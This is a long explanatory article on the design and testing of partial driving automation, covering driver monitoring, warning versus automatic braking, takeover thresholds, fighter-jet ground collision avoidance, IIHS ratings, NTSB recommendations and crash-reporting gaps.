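The Driver-Environment-Vehicle framework, or DEV, combines several of these triggers. Halin and colleagues propose estimating how much of the driver's capacity is missing, how much of the driving the automation cannot do, and how demanding the surroundings are. For a fixed level of demand, they define:

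cumulative deficit = driver's deficit + vehicle's deficit − 1

Both deficits run from 0 to 1. Suppose the vehicle's deficit is 0.6 and the driver's is 0.3. The cumulative deficit is −0.1, so together they have slightly more capacity than the task requires. If the driver becomes drowsy and the driver's deficit rises to 0.5, the cumulative deficit becomes +0.1 and their combined capacity is too low. Halin and colleagues suggest that the car act before this happens, if necessary by making a safety stop.

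The sum usefully describes the problem but is not yet a rule for controlling a car. It holds only if the driver and the automation make up for each other's weaknesses. In San Antonio, both failed to respond to the same stopped Honda, and spare capacity elsewhere did not help. Halin and colleagues also leave open how to measure the demands of the surroundings and how to choose the best level of automation when there is capacity to spare.

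Some adaptations require very little certainty. In one of Inagaki and Itoh's examples, a driver who wants to overtake keeps checking the mirror, and the car prepares its emergency brakes in case the vehicle ahead slows down. If that vehicle doesn't slow down, the car returns the brakes to standby and the driver never knows. An uncertain estimate is good enough here because preparing the brakes needlessly does almost no harm.

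### The case for letting the machine decide

A car that brakes automatically departs from the principle of human-centered automation, which gives final authority to the person responsible for safety. Charles Billings, who wrote about aviation, argued in 1997 that users almost always know more than the machine about the state of the world and what it implies. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic also requires drivers to have their vehicle under control "in all circumstances."

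Inagaki replies that the principle depends on who the operator is. An airline pilot is highly trained, while an ordinary driver may have had no instruction since getting a license. Drivers' abilities also vary from day to day. Requiring drivers to request help has a further weakness. William Rouse pointed out in 1988 that people are least able to deal with an aid when they need it most. For example, a driver who has fallen asleep cannot press a button to ask the car to steer.

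Inagaki sees no serious objection to a machine acting for someone who is unable to act, but considers it more controversial for a machine to stop people from doing what they want. The distinction is sensible, but a car can't directly observe whether a driver is unable to brake or has decided not to. A car designed to brake only for drivers who can't may therefore overrule some who chose not to. How far the objection to overruling people applies to such a car depends largely on how often it misjudges the driver.

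### Warning compared with action

Inagaki and Sheridan examine this question with probabilities. In their braking example, the software first checks whether the traffic situation is dangerous, for instance because the car ahead is slowing sharply. If so, it checks whether the driver is braking. It supports the driver only if it detects danger and no braking. Assuming that the two checks make their errors independently, the chance of preventing an accident when the driver has failed to brake is:

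with a warning: P(detects danger) × P(detects no braking) × P(driver responds)

with automatic braking: P(detects danger) × P(detects no braking)

Suppose these probabilities are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.70. The warning then prevents 66 percent of accidents, and automatic braking prevents 94 percent. Braking can never do worse than the warning here, because the model assumes the brakes work properly and in time, while the warning also depends on the driver.

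A false warning and false emergency braking are equally likely, but a false warning is annoying, while false braking may cause the car behind to crash into this one. Only the check on the traffic can prevent false braking. The check on the driver cannot, because a driver on a clear road is right not to brake.

That check must produce very few false alarms. If the software assesses the traffic once a second and wrongly detects danger once in a million assessments, it will brake falsely about every 278 hours. If the driver misses a real emergency only once in 2,000 hours, the car will brake falsely about seven times for each emergency the driver misses.

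In the lane-change example, the software works in the opposite order. It first infers that the driver is about to change lanes, then checks for a vehicle coming up from behind. Judging a driver's intentions is harder than detecting whether a foot is on the brake, so more errors are likely. But if the car stiffens the wheel after wrongly inferring a lane change, a driver who isn't steering may not notice. A false warning is audible whether or not the driver is steering.

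Waiting gives the software more information and reduces false responses, but it leaves a warned driver less time to react. Automatic brakes need very little time, so a car that can brake itself may wait longer than one that can only warn the driver.

### What happened in the simulator

The experimental results are less clear than the model. Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, tested ten students aged 21 to 24 in a moving simulator. The students drove at about 80 km/h while answering a spoken sum every three seconds, a task meant to reduce their awareness of the traffic. In one scenario, the driver had to change lanes while a faster car was in the blind spot. In another, a faster car cut in and braked. Each student faced each scenario twice with each kind of support.

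| Collisions | No support | Spoken warning | Car acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver changes lanes toward a hidden car | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Another car cuts in and brakes | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

When the car acted instead of warning the driver, it steered against the driver to stay in its lane in the first scenario and braked in the second. Drivers had far fewer collisions with either kind of support than without it, but the differences between warning and acting are too small to show which was safer. Everyone drove without support first, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

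Drivers rated the warning and the car's action as about equally effective in both scenarios. They accepted automatic braking as readily as a warning, but accepted the steering intervention less readily. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people welcome a machine that does what they have failed to do but resent one that blocks what they are trying to do. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, that people dislike a car turning the wheel against them more than a car braking for them.

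Surprise may also affect whether people accept an automatic intervention. In *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007), participants accepted interventions initiated by the system as long as these could not take them by surprise. Inagaki and others had earlier proposed adding a step to Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation to reduce surprise in emergencies. At level 6, the machine gives the person limited time to veto an action, and at level 7 it acts first and informs them afterwards. At the new level 6.5, it acts and tells them what it is doing at the same time. At 120 km/h, a car travels 67 meters during a two-second veto period, whereas a short message such as "Car on your right" can accompany the resistance in the wheel without delaying it.

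### How sure the car should be

Comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes shows how much evidence the car needs. Let p be the probability that the driver is unable to act. If the car takes over, it makes a mistake when the driver is able, at a cost of C_false. If it waits, it makes a mistake when the driver is unable, at a cost of C_miss. The expected costs are:

taking over: (1 − p) × C_false

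waiting: p × C_miss

Taking over is better when (1 − p) × C_false is less than p × C_miss. Adding p × C_false to both sides and rearranging gives the rule:

take over when p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed takeover is as harmful as a needless one, the car should take over when p exceeds 50 percent, but if it is nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 10 percent. The rule assumes a takeover prevents all the harm. If it prevents only half, the designer should halve C_miss, which raises the threshold.

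Each possible response has its own threshold. Suppose that failing to notice that the driver is unable to drive does 100 units of harm, slowing down gently when unnecessary does 10, and stopping in traffic when unnecessary does 100. The car should then slow down when p exceeds about 9 percent and stop when it exceeds 50 percent. This is a reason to escalate in steps, since the car can act mildly while it collects the evidence it needs to act drastically.

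An unanswered alert is part of that evidence. In the following illustrative example, 1 percent of drivers who receive an alert are unable to act. An unable driver fails to respond 95 percent of the time and an able driver 2 percent. After one unanswered alert, the probability that the driver is unable is:

(0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 32 percent

If a second alert provides independent evidence, the probability after two unanswered alerts is:

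(0.01 × 0.95²) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95² + 0.99 × 0.02²) = 96 percent

With the costs above, the car should slow down after the first unanswered alert and stop after the second.

### Why repeated alerts are not independent

An able driver who misses one alert is much more likely than average to miss the next, because the cause is often still there. The driver may have loud music on, or may not understand what response the alert requires. The sensor may also be at fault, as when the Tesla's torque sensor failed to register a hand resting on the wheel.

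The table compares the case where misses are independent with one where an able driver who has missed one alert has a 50% chance of missing each later one. The last column shows the results if only one alert in 100,000 is given to an unable driver, which may be more realistic if "unable" means unconscious and the car gives reminders every few kilometers.

| Unanswered alerts | 1% unable, independent | 1% unable, able drivers miss later alerts half the time | 1 in 100,000 unable, independent |
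|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 96% | 48% | 2% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 63% | 52% |

When two alerts can fail for the same reason, two failures to respond no longer justify a stop, and repeating the same chime adds less evidence than it seems to. A designer can get more evidence from the second alert by changing the sense it uses and how the car detects the response. For instance, the car could follow a chime with a pulse of the brakes, which loud music would not hide. It could also check the driver's eyes with a camera as well as checking the steering wheel, because a faulty torque sensor would not affect the camera.

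The starting probability should also depend on data the car already has, which one fixed sequence for everyone would ignore. If the camera has recorded closed eyes for several seconds, the probability is far above 1 in 100,000 before the car gives any alert, so the car can escalate faster.

### Fighter aircraft that wait until the last moment

Military aviation has used automatic takeover for more than a decade. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Sometimes the pilot is disoriented or concentrating on something else. In a tight turn, acceleration can also drain blood from the brain and make the pilot lose consciousness, and a warning is then useless. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research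 that puts the total incapacitation at 28 seconds.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes how it saved a student who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 G. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor radioed the student to recover. With less than four seconds left, the system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it into a 5-G climb. Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path.

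The US Air Force ranked preventing collisions last among its requirements for the automatic ground collision avoidance system, after doing no harm and not interfering. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise puts preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. The FAA VAIL project's *gcas introduction* explains that if the system can't verify a sensor reading it needs, it may switch itself off rather than risk a harmful maneuver. Pilots then need a clear indication that it is off, or they may count on protection they do not have.

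This order makes sense because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose. A system that kept pulling them up would get in the way, and they might stop trusting it. Designers therefore aim for interventions that are "timely and aggressive." Altunkaya and Özkol define an intervention as timely if the aircraft's closest approach to the ground equals a preset safety margin, and as aggressive if the recovery uses the strongest command allowed. If a gentler maneuver would have been enough, the system acted too early, because the pilot still had time to make a sharper one.

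Waiting also makes it much easier to tell able pilots from unable ones, because most able pilots pull up before the final moment. A pilot who has not pulled up by then is much more likely to need help. Waiting therefore raises p in the decision rule while a successful rescue is still possible.

Shapiro reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. The US Air Force introduced it on the F-16 in 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s will also get it.

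The count of saves comes from one of the system's developers, and it doesn't include how often the system intervened needlessly or failed to prevent a crash. Counting a save also requires judging that the pilot would otherwise have died. In the student's case, the instructor did not know at first whether the system or the student had recovered the aircraft, but the cockpit recording showed which. Cars should keep similar recordings of every intervention.

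Carmakers can only partly copy the principle of waiting, because a car has to detect moving vehicles and people and has no direction that is almost always safe. The ground does not move, and an aircraft can usually avoid it by climbing.

The last moment to act also depends on what the driver intends to do. Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s² and is closing on a stopped vehicle at 30 m/s. It must brake at least 1.9 seconds before impact to avoid a collision. Moving two meters to the side at 5 m/s² takes only about 0.9 seconds, so an attentive driver may still be planning to steer around the vehicle when the car has to brake. If the car waits until the driver can no longer steer clear, it will be too late to stop. Unless the car can steer around the obstacle itself, preventing the crash at that speed means accepting some needless interventions.

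### Stopping for a driver who does not respond

A driver may also fall asleep or become ill when there is no obstacle ahead. Ford's Mach-E eventually brakes if the driver ignores its warnings, and the 2020 Tesla slowed down in the last step of its warning sequence. Volkswagen's Emergency Assist and Mercedes-Benz's Active Emergency Stop Assist can bring the car to a standstill with its hazard lights on. All of these systems act only when the driver fails to respond, so an escalating sequence would not have stopped the car in San Antonio, where the driver kept responding to the alerts.

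There is little direct evidence of how many crashes these functions prevent, because drivers rarely lose consciousness at the wheel and a car that stops without hitting anything may never appear in accident statistics. The Tesla study gives some idea of how common false alarms are. The car reached its final step about once every 760 miles (1,220 km), and one driver accounted for most of these cases. When the video showed the driver's hands, at least one was usually on the wheel as the sequence began. If the car had stopped completely each time, most of the stops might have been for drivers who were able to drive.

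Stopping in a live lane is itself dangerous because it leaves a stationary car on the motorway, the same kind of hazard that the Fords hit in both BlueCruise crashes.

Slower braking gives the traffic behind more time to react, but the car travels further with nobody supervising it. From 120 km/h, a car that brakes at 2 m/s² takes 17 seconds and 278 meters to stop. At 4 m/s², it takes 8 seconds and 139 meters. The gentler stop is usually better when the road ahead is clear and lane detection is reliable, but a car that is losing the lane markings may not be able to stay in its lane for 278 meters.

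Reaching the hard shoulder would be safer still. In the simulator study *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues programmed the car to slow down and pull over if nobody answered a takeover request, but it never had to. On a real motorway, pulling over may require several lane changes and sensors that can detect fast traffic approaching from behind. A car without such sensors could at least continue slowly to a wider or straighter stretch of road before stopping, provided it can detect the lane.

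### Handing control back

After an intervention, the car has to decide when the driver is ready to resume. Schwarz and colleagues studied ordinary takeovers with 20 people, who answered trivia questions while the car drove itself on a highway. After taking the controls, the participants needed 15 to 25 seconds before their driving returned to normal. At 110 km/h, a car covers 460 to 760 meters in that time. Earlier research cited in the study suggests that fully stable control can take up to 40 seconds.

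These drivers were awake, and the car had asked them to take over. A driver whose car has just braked hard to avoid a collision may be startled and not know what happened. One who has just woken up is probably in a worse state. A hand on the wheel is therefore weak evidence that the driver is ready.

The car could instead return control in stages. It could first wait until the driver has watched the road for several seconds and responded correctly to a small steering task, then let the driver steer while it keeps controlling speed. It could continue to help with both steering and speed for about half a minute. Halin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Herzberger and others, a "diagnostic takeover request," which uses the driver's response to the request to predict whether the takeover will be risky.

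The driver also needs a way to cancel a mistaken intervention at once, but an incapacitated driver must not cancel a necessary one by accident. In the Delft experiment, a torque of 0.2 newton meters was enough to override traded steering. An unconscious driver who slumps against the wheel could easily exceed that, or press the accelerator. During an emergency stop, it would be better to require a higher torque and evidence from the camera that the driver is awake. If the driver seems to be asleep or drunk, the car should complete the stop and keep the automation locked afterwards.

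Aircraft have more room for error than cars when automation returns control. Auto GCAS may return control to a pilot who is still recovering from a blackout, but an aircraft that is level and well above the ground can fly for a while without pilot input. A car that returns steering just before a bend leaves the driver only a few seconds to react.

### Switching back and forth

If a car takes over whenever p rises above 50 percent and returns control whenever it falls below, small changes in the estimate could make it switch repeatedly. A designer can prevent this with separate thresholds, for instance by taking over at 50 percent and returning control only after p has stayed below 5 percent for ten seconds. The delay makes a mistaken takeover last longer, which is another reason to let an alert driver cancel it deliberately.

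A slower kind of instability is harder to prevent. Halin and colleagues warn that the driver may pay less attention when the car does more. The software may detect this and have the car do still more. Each step looks reasonable, but the driver ends up doing almost nothing. To break the cycle, the designer can make the car respond to mild inattention by slowing down or asking for more involvement, and reserve a takeover for signs that the driver is unable to act.

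Frequent automatic changes also leave drivers unsure what the car is doing. De Winter and colleagues note that people are more likely to act as if the automation were in a different mode when it has many modes and can switch between them by itself. A few distinct states, each with a clear sound when it begins and ends, are safer than continuous adjustments that drivers can't follow.

### Drivers who lean on the safety net

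Drivers may take more risks in a car that can rescue them. Japanese regulators were so concerned about this that early automatic braking systems there were designed only to reduce the damage from a collision, not to prevent it, according to Inagaki (2011) in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*.

Inagaki thought the concern about overreliance was exaggerated for emergency braking. Drivers rarely see it work, so they have little experience on which to base trust. It acts for only a few seconds, too short a time for them to do anything else useful, and they cannot step in if it fails. Inagaki therefore doubted that people would risk their lives by depending on it.

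The argument is plausible but incomplete. A driver does gain something if having automatic brakes makes it feel safe to read messages throughout the trip. Inagaki offered no data on how drivers with emergency braking behave. Some of the Volvo drivers did expect the car to avoid the obstacle, but that expectation may have come from its smooth routine driving rather than from a belief in emergency braking.

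Emergency stops may tempt drivers more, because a tired driver who knows the car will stop if they fall asleep has a reason to keep going. Carmakers should therefore avoid advertising the function as a way to get home when tired. They can also discourage drivers from relying on it by locking the automation for the rest of the trip, as IIHS recommends, so that a driver who wakes up on the hard shoulder cannot switch it back on.

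## Testing whether the design works

Even with an accurate camera and well-timed reminders, a car can leave its driver unprepared. The designer therefore has to test the finished design with the people who will use it, starting with what they believe it does.

### Testing what drivers understand

In a prediction test, drivers watch clips filmed from the driver's seat. Each clip stops before the outcome, and the driver says what the car will do next. The designer also has to run the car through the same scenes to check the answers. About half of the scenes should be ones the car can handle, so that a driver who always predicts failure doesn't score well.

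Pairs of nearly identical clips are the best way to test whether a driver has learned a limit. For the 2022 Mach-E, one clip could show the car approaching a stopped car at 100 km/h, and the other could show the same scene at 120 km/h. Ford's cruise control can slow down for the stopped car in the first clip, but by design it doesn't respond in the second. A driver who gives the same answer for both has not learned the limit.

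Each model needs its own test. Drivers must supervise all Level 2 cars, but in a survey the NTSB cites, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their system as self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent across three manufacturers.

To test whether drivers' trust matches a car's reliability, a designer can ask them how many times out of 100 the car would cope with a particular situation. A rating from 1 to 7 can't show this, because nobody can measure the car's reliability on that scale. Suppose a car copes with 95 percent of gentle bends and 45 percent of stopped vehicles. A driver who answers 70 percent for both is right on average but doesn't know which situation needs more attention. Another driver, who answers 90 percent for bends and 60 percent for stopped vehicles, trusts the car slightly too much on average but knows to watch more closely for stopped vehicles.

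### Reaching a limit without warning

The Volvo experiments showed that drivers may know about a limit and still not act on it. A designer therefore has to observe what drivers do when the car reaches a limit without announcing it.

The drive before the failure should be long and uneventful, since people tend to be alert when they have just started. Each person can take the test only once, because after one failure they will expect another.

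Using each person only once means the test needs many people. If 30 people take it and nobody crashes, the true crash rate could still be nearly 10 percent, because even with a risk of 9.5 percent, a group of 30 would have no crashes about one time in 20. Ruling out a risk of 1 percent to the same standard takes about 300 people without a crash. A test with a few dozen drivers can expose a bad design, but it is too small to show that a design is safe.

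### Why satisfaction and speed mislead

Satisfaction scores are much easier to collect, but they mostly measure comfort. In Picco's experiment, drivers sped most with the speed feedback they liked best. A silent failure lowers satisfaction only if the driver notices it, so a car that fails silently may score higher than one that reports its failures.

Average takeover time can also mislead. Suppose 20 people test each of two displays. With the first, all 20 take over, after 3 seconds on average. With the second, 15 take over, after 2 seconds on average, and five never do. The second display looks better because the average leaves out the five people who never took over.

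Operators can respond quickly but choose the wrong action. In the experiment by Eriksson and colleagues, drivers who saw a sphere around the slow vehicle put a hand on the wheel as promptly as the others, but were more likely to brake when the next lane was free. A test should record how many people responded, whether they chose correctly and how close they came to a crash. It should continue for at least half a minute after a takeover, because driving takes time to return to normal.

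### The IIHS safeguards rating

Carmakers can run these tests privately and publish only the good results. IIHS puts every car through the same tests and publishes the scores. The table combines the requirements IIHS published in 2024 with the category scores for 14 systems on its ratings page. The other systems in each category scored acceptable or marginal.

| Category | What the tests require | Good | Poor |
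|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | The car reacts to a covered camera or face, a driver looking down, and hands that are off the wheel or, in hands-free systems, holding something | 0 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, and a third kind or a slowdown before 20 seconds | 4 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | A slowdown within 35 seconds, a call for help and a lockout | 1 | 3 |
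| Lane changes | The driver starts or confirms each one | 12 | 2 |
| Cruise control after a stop | It does not resume by itself after two minutes, or if the driver is looking away | 7 | 3 |
| Cooperative steering | Lane centering stays on when the driver steers within the lane | 11 | 3 |
| Safety features | The automation requires a fastened seat belt, automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention | 3 | 8 |

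Ford's two systems got the best scores for driver monitoring and good scores for reminders. IIHS tested them on a Mustang Mach-E, the model in both BlueCruise crashes. BlueCruise did not react when the test driver's hands were holding a foam block the size of a phone, a weakness relevant to the Philadelphia crash, where the driver was probably using a phone. The tests missed the weakness that mattered in San Antonio because the test driver looks away continuously, while the San Antonio driver kept glancing up and resetting the timer.

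IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) also specifies easy test conditions. Engineers test in daylight and good weather, on flat, straight roads with clear lane lines, and the driver wears no sunglasses when the car has to track their eyes. Both BlueCruise crashes happened at night. Engineers run most tests three times, which is enough to find a missing function but not one that works unreliably. A camera that fails in a quarter of attempts would still pass three in a row 42 percent of the time.

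The IIHS rating does not cover whether the status display is accurate or whether owners understand the system. None of the requirements for a good rating limits false reminders, so a car that constantly bothered attentive drivers could still earn one. Consumer Reports, which also rates these systems, disagrees with IIHS about some of the same vehicles, according to the NTSB. A buyer can use either rating to find out which safeguards a car has, but neither can replace a test with ordinary drivers.

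### European, UN and Chinese rules

Regulations put stronger pressure on carmakers than ratings do, because they can keep a car off the market. Larkin (2026) reported in *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning Systems Now Mandatory Across All New EU Vehicles* that since July 7, 2026, all new cars, trucks and buses sold in the EU have had to include a system that warns distracted drivers. The requirement had applied to new models since 2024. In practice, carmakers need to track the driver's head and eyes to meet it, because steering and lane keeping reveal too little about where the driver is looking.

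The rule applies whether or not the automation is on. It deals with visual distraction, so a car can comply without detecting that its driver is drunk or thinking about something else. It also doesn't cover whether the car reveals its own limits.

Countries that apply UN Regulation 171 use it to approve driver control assistance systems, the UN's term for systems that steer and control speed under the driver's supervision. The car must check that the driver is engaged and escalate its warnings if not. Later amendments allowed hands-free driving and maneuvers that the car starts by itself on motorways, which makes the driver monitoring requirements more important. Approval comes before sale, so the tests cannot show what owners will do after months of use.

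Regulators also disagree about particular products. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that a Swedish transport authority recommended voting against a Europe-wide rollout of Tesla's supervised self-driving software unless Tesla removed the software's ability to exceed speed limits. In June 2026, a UN forum approved separate rules for automated driving systems.

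In July 2026, China was still considering tighter oversight of advanced driver assistance after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, according to Claims Journal.

### What the NTSB recommended

The US has no performance standard for driver monitoring or for partial automation as a whole. After investigating the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB sent six new recommendations to the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford on April 14, 2026.

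| Subject | Recommendation | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Warn about short glances away that add up, distinguish the road from a phone held in front of it, and time alerts to keep looks away short | NHTSA, for all new Level 2 cars, and Ford, for its new cars |
| Speed and automatic braking | Keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and limit how far the car can exceed the speed limit | Ford |
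| Data recording | Record whether the automation was available and on, which alerts the driver received and which systems had faults | NHTSA |
| Crash notification | Make new Level 2 cars notify their manufacturer of serious crashes | NHTSA |
| Overall design | Issue guidelines on keeping drivers engaged, preventing misuse, using safety systems together and setting maximum speeds | Department of Transportation |

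The recommendation on speed addresses a mismatch between the speeds the car allows and what its brakes can do. Hands-free BlueCruise in the crash cars worked at up to 80 mph (129 km/h), and the version that requires hands on the wheel at up to 113 mph (182 km/h). Drivers could set Ford's speed-limit-aware cruise control to as much as 20 mph over the limit, so even with that feature on, the Ford in Philadelphia could have driven at 65 mph (105 km/h) through the 45 mph roadworks.

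A new US standard requires automatic braking to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph (145 km/h), the brakes only have to activate before impact. Braking too late to stop can still save lives. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit the stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it braked at the last point where a car going 62 mph could still stop in time. The probability of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent. However, the standard doesn't require a car at 74 mph to brake that early, so it doesn't guarantee this benefit.

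Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and pointed out that one of the drivers had been drinking. NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and that it had three pending investigations into BlueCruise, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the updated version of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes.

The NTSB cannot compel anyone to act. It asked the Department of Transportation and NHTSA for automation data requirements in 2017 and judged their response unacceptable in 2020. In 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to begin work on a rule for recording such data. The two recommendations to Ford apply only to new vehicles, so Ford could adopt both and leave existing cars unchanged.

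### Crashes that manufacturers never hear about

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes they know about if a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash must be reported if someone died or went to the hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. Crashes that the manufacturer doesn't know about go unreported.

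Tesla filed 2,439 reports by December 2025, about 85 percent of the total. Nine manufacturers filed fewer than ten each. Tesla's share of the reports may not match its share of the crashes, because manufacturers differ in how they learn of crashes. In 83 percent of Tesla's reports, the company had learned of the crash from data its cars transmitted. Ford's cars also transmitted data, but not whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it.

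Suppose one manufacturer learns of 90 percent of its crashes and another learns of 10 percent. If the first has 100 crashes and the second has 300, the database will contain 90 reports from the first and 30 from the second. The safer system would look three times as dangerous, and its manufacturer would get bad publicity because it had built better reporting.

The records inside the cars had gaps as well. In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module did not record the crash, and investigators could not find out why. In Philadelphia, the module saved only two seconds of data before the impact, along with images of 120 by 160 pixels. Neither car recorded whether its speed-limit-aware cruise control was on, so the NTSB inferred this from the car's speed. Investigators needed Ford's help to establish that BlueCruise was on, and Ford had to get a special tool from its supplier to read the driver monitoring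 system's data.

Without these details, a designer who sees only speed and braking in a crash record can't tell whether the driver ignored an alert or never received one. The designer would need to make the alert more forceful in the first case and improve the sensor in the second. Since July 2024, the EU has required all new passenger cars to record the state of their safety systems, which captures most of this information. In 2024, the US extended the recording time from 5 seconds to 20 but did not add automation data.

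Better crash reports would not be enough to calculate a crash rate, which also requires the distance driven with the automation on. The NTSB asked NHTSA to collect this mileage in 2017, but the NTSB's new recommendations don't include that request.

### Whether partial automation reduces crashes

The best direct evidence comes from a 2024 study that the NTSB describes. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After she adjusted for factors such as headlights and visibility, the cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates.

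The study covered Nissans from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, so it is weak evidence about current systems. It also counted crashes in cars that had the feature whether or not it was on. If drivers use a system for 20 percent of their distance and it prevents a quarter of the crashes over that distance, total crashes fall by only 5 percent. A change that small is hard to detect, whether it is a decrease or an increase. The study therefore doesn't support claims of a large safety benefit, but it can't rule out a small effect in either direction.

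Large mileage totals can make crash rates look more precise than they are. Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers passed one billion miles in the fall of 2026. Ford had reported three fatal crashes involving its Level 2 systems by the end of 2025. Dividing the crashes by the miles gives 0.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, compared with roughly one on all US roads.

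That comparison is close to worthless. The two figures cover different periods, and the crash reports include hands-on driving while the mileage does not. Hands-free BlueCruise works only in fairly new cars and on motorways, which are safer than other roads. Ford may also be unaware of some crashes. Even with perfect records, chance could easily produce three crashes whether the expected number was one or eight. A fair comparison would need the same kinds of car on the same roads, with the automation on and off.

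*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 percent lower. Mileage records from Waymo made the comparison possible, but the researchers had to read the crash descriptions and judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. The result applies to Level 4 cars with nobody at the wheel. It doesn't show how safe a Level 2 car is, because that depends on a person watching.

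Crash avoidance features have better evidence behind them than partial automation does, but they help only if drivers leave them on. *New IAG study* (Hines, 2026) reports that an Australian insurer found 60 percent of drivers disable safety systems and estimated that keeping them on could prevent 7,850 casualties. The study concerns driver assistance in general, but it suggests a simple measure for any design, which is how many owners have switched it off after a few months.

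Homendy put the case against hands-free systems more strongly, saying they are convenient but don't improve safety because their users often pay less attention, according to the Associated Press' *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety* (2026). There is fairly good evidence that drivers do more unrelated things with automation on, but no one has measured how far steadier steering and speed control make up for it.

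### Enforcement in late 2026

Without a performance standard, NHTSA mainly acts through defect investigations and recalls, after cars are on the road. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes two investigations of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. One, which NHTSA escalated in March 2026, covers 3.2 million cars and concerns possible silent failures, in which the system fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers about it. The other, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and concerns traffic violations and crashes.

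In a September 2026 letter, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Department of Transportation to act on misuse of Tesla's systems. He cited 43 videos, found by NBC News, of people who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated the safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera, or when drivers use sunglasses or hats to defeat it. Tesla says its systems require fully attentive drivers.

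The videos of drivers sleeping in moving cars can't show how common this is, because people rarely film drivers who stay awake, and some of the videos may be staged. Designers can still use them as test cases. Closed eyes are among the easiest signs for a camera to detect, so even one genuine video of a driver sleeping for a minute would need an explanation.

### A checklist

Each of these tests targets a failure that has occurred on the road or in an experiment.

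| Test | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|
| Ask drivers to predict the car's behavior in pairs of similar scenes, one within its limits and one beyond them | Drivers expect the car to cope because it coped somewhere similar |
| Ask how often the car would cope with each situation, and compare the answers with measurements | Trust is right on average but does not change with conditions |
| Feed the glances recorded in San Antonio to the monitoring software | Brief looks at the road reset the timer |
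| Have a test driver look at a phone held at the top of the wheel, by day and at night | The camera records the phone as the road |
| Compare the status display with an independent measurement on worn and clear markings | The display misses lost lanes or reports them falsely |
| Present an obstacle without warning after half an hour of smooth driving | Attentive drivers wait for the car to act |
| Film ordinary owners for at least a month | Drivers learn to silence reminders without watching the road, or switch the system off |
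| Simulate an unconscious driver, and an attentive one whose grip the sensor misses | The car stops too late, or stops for someone who can drive |
| Trigger a simulated crash and cut the power | The record is lost, or the manufacturer never learns of the crash |
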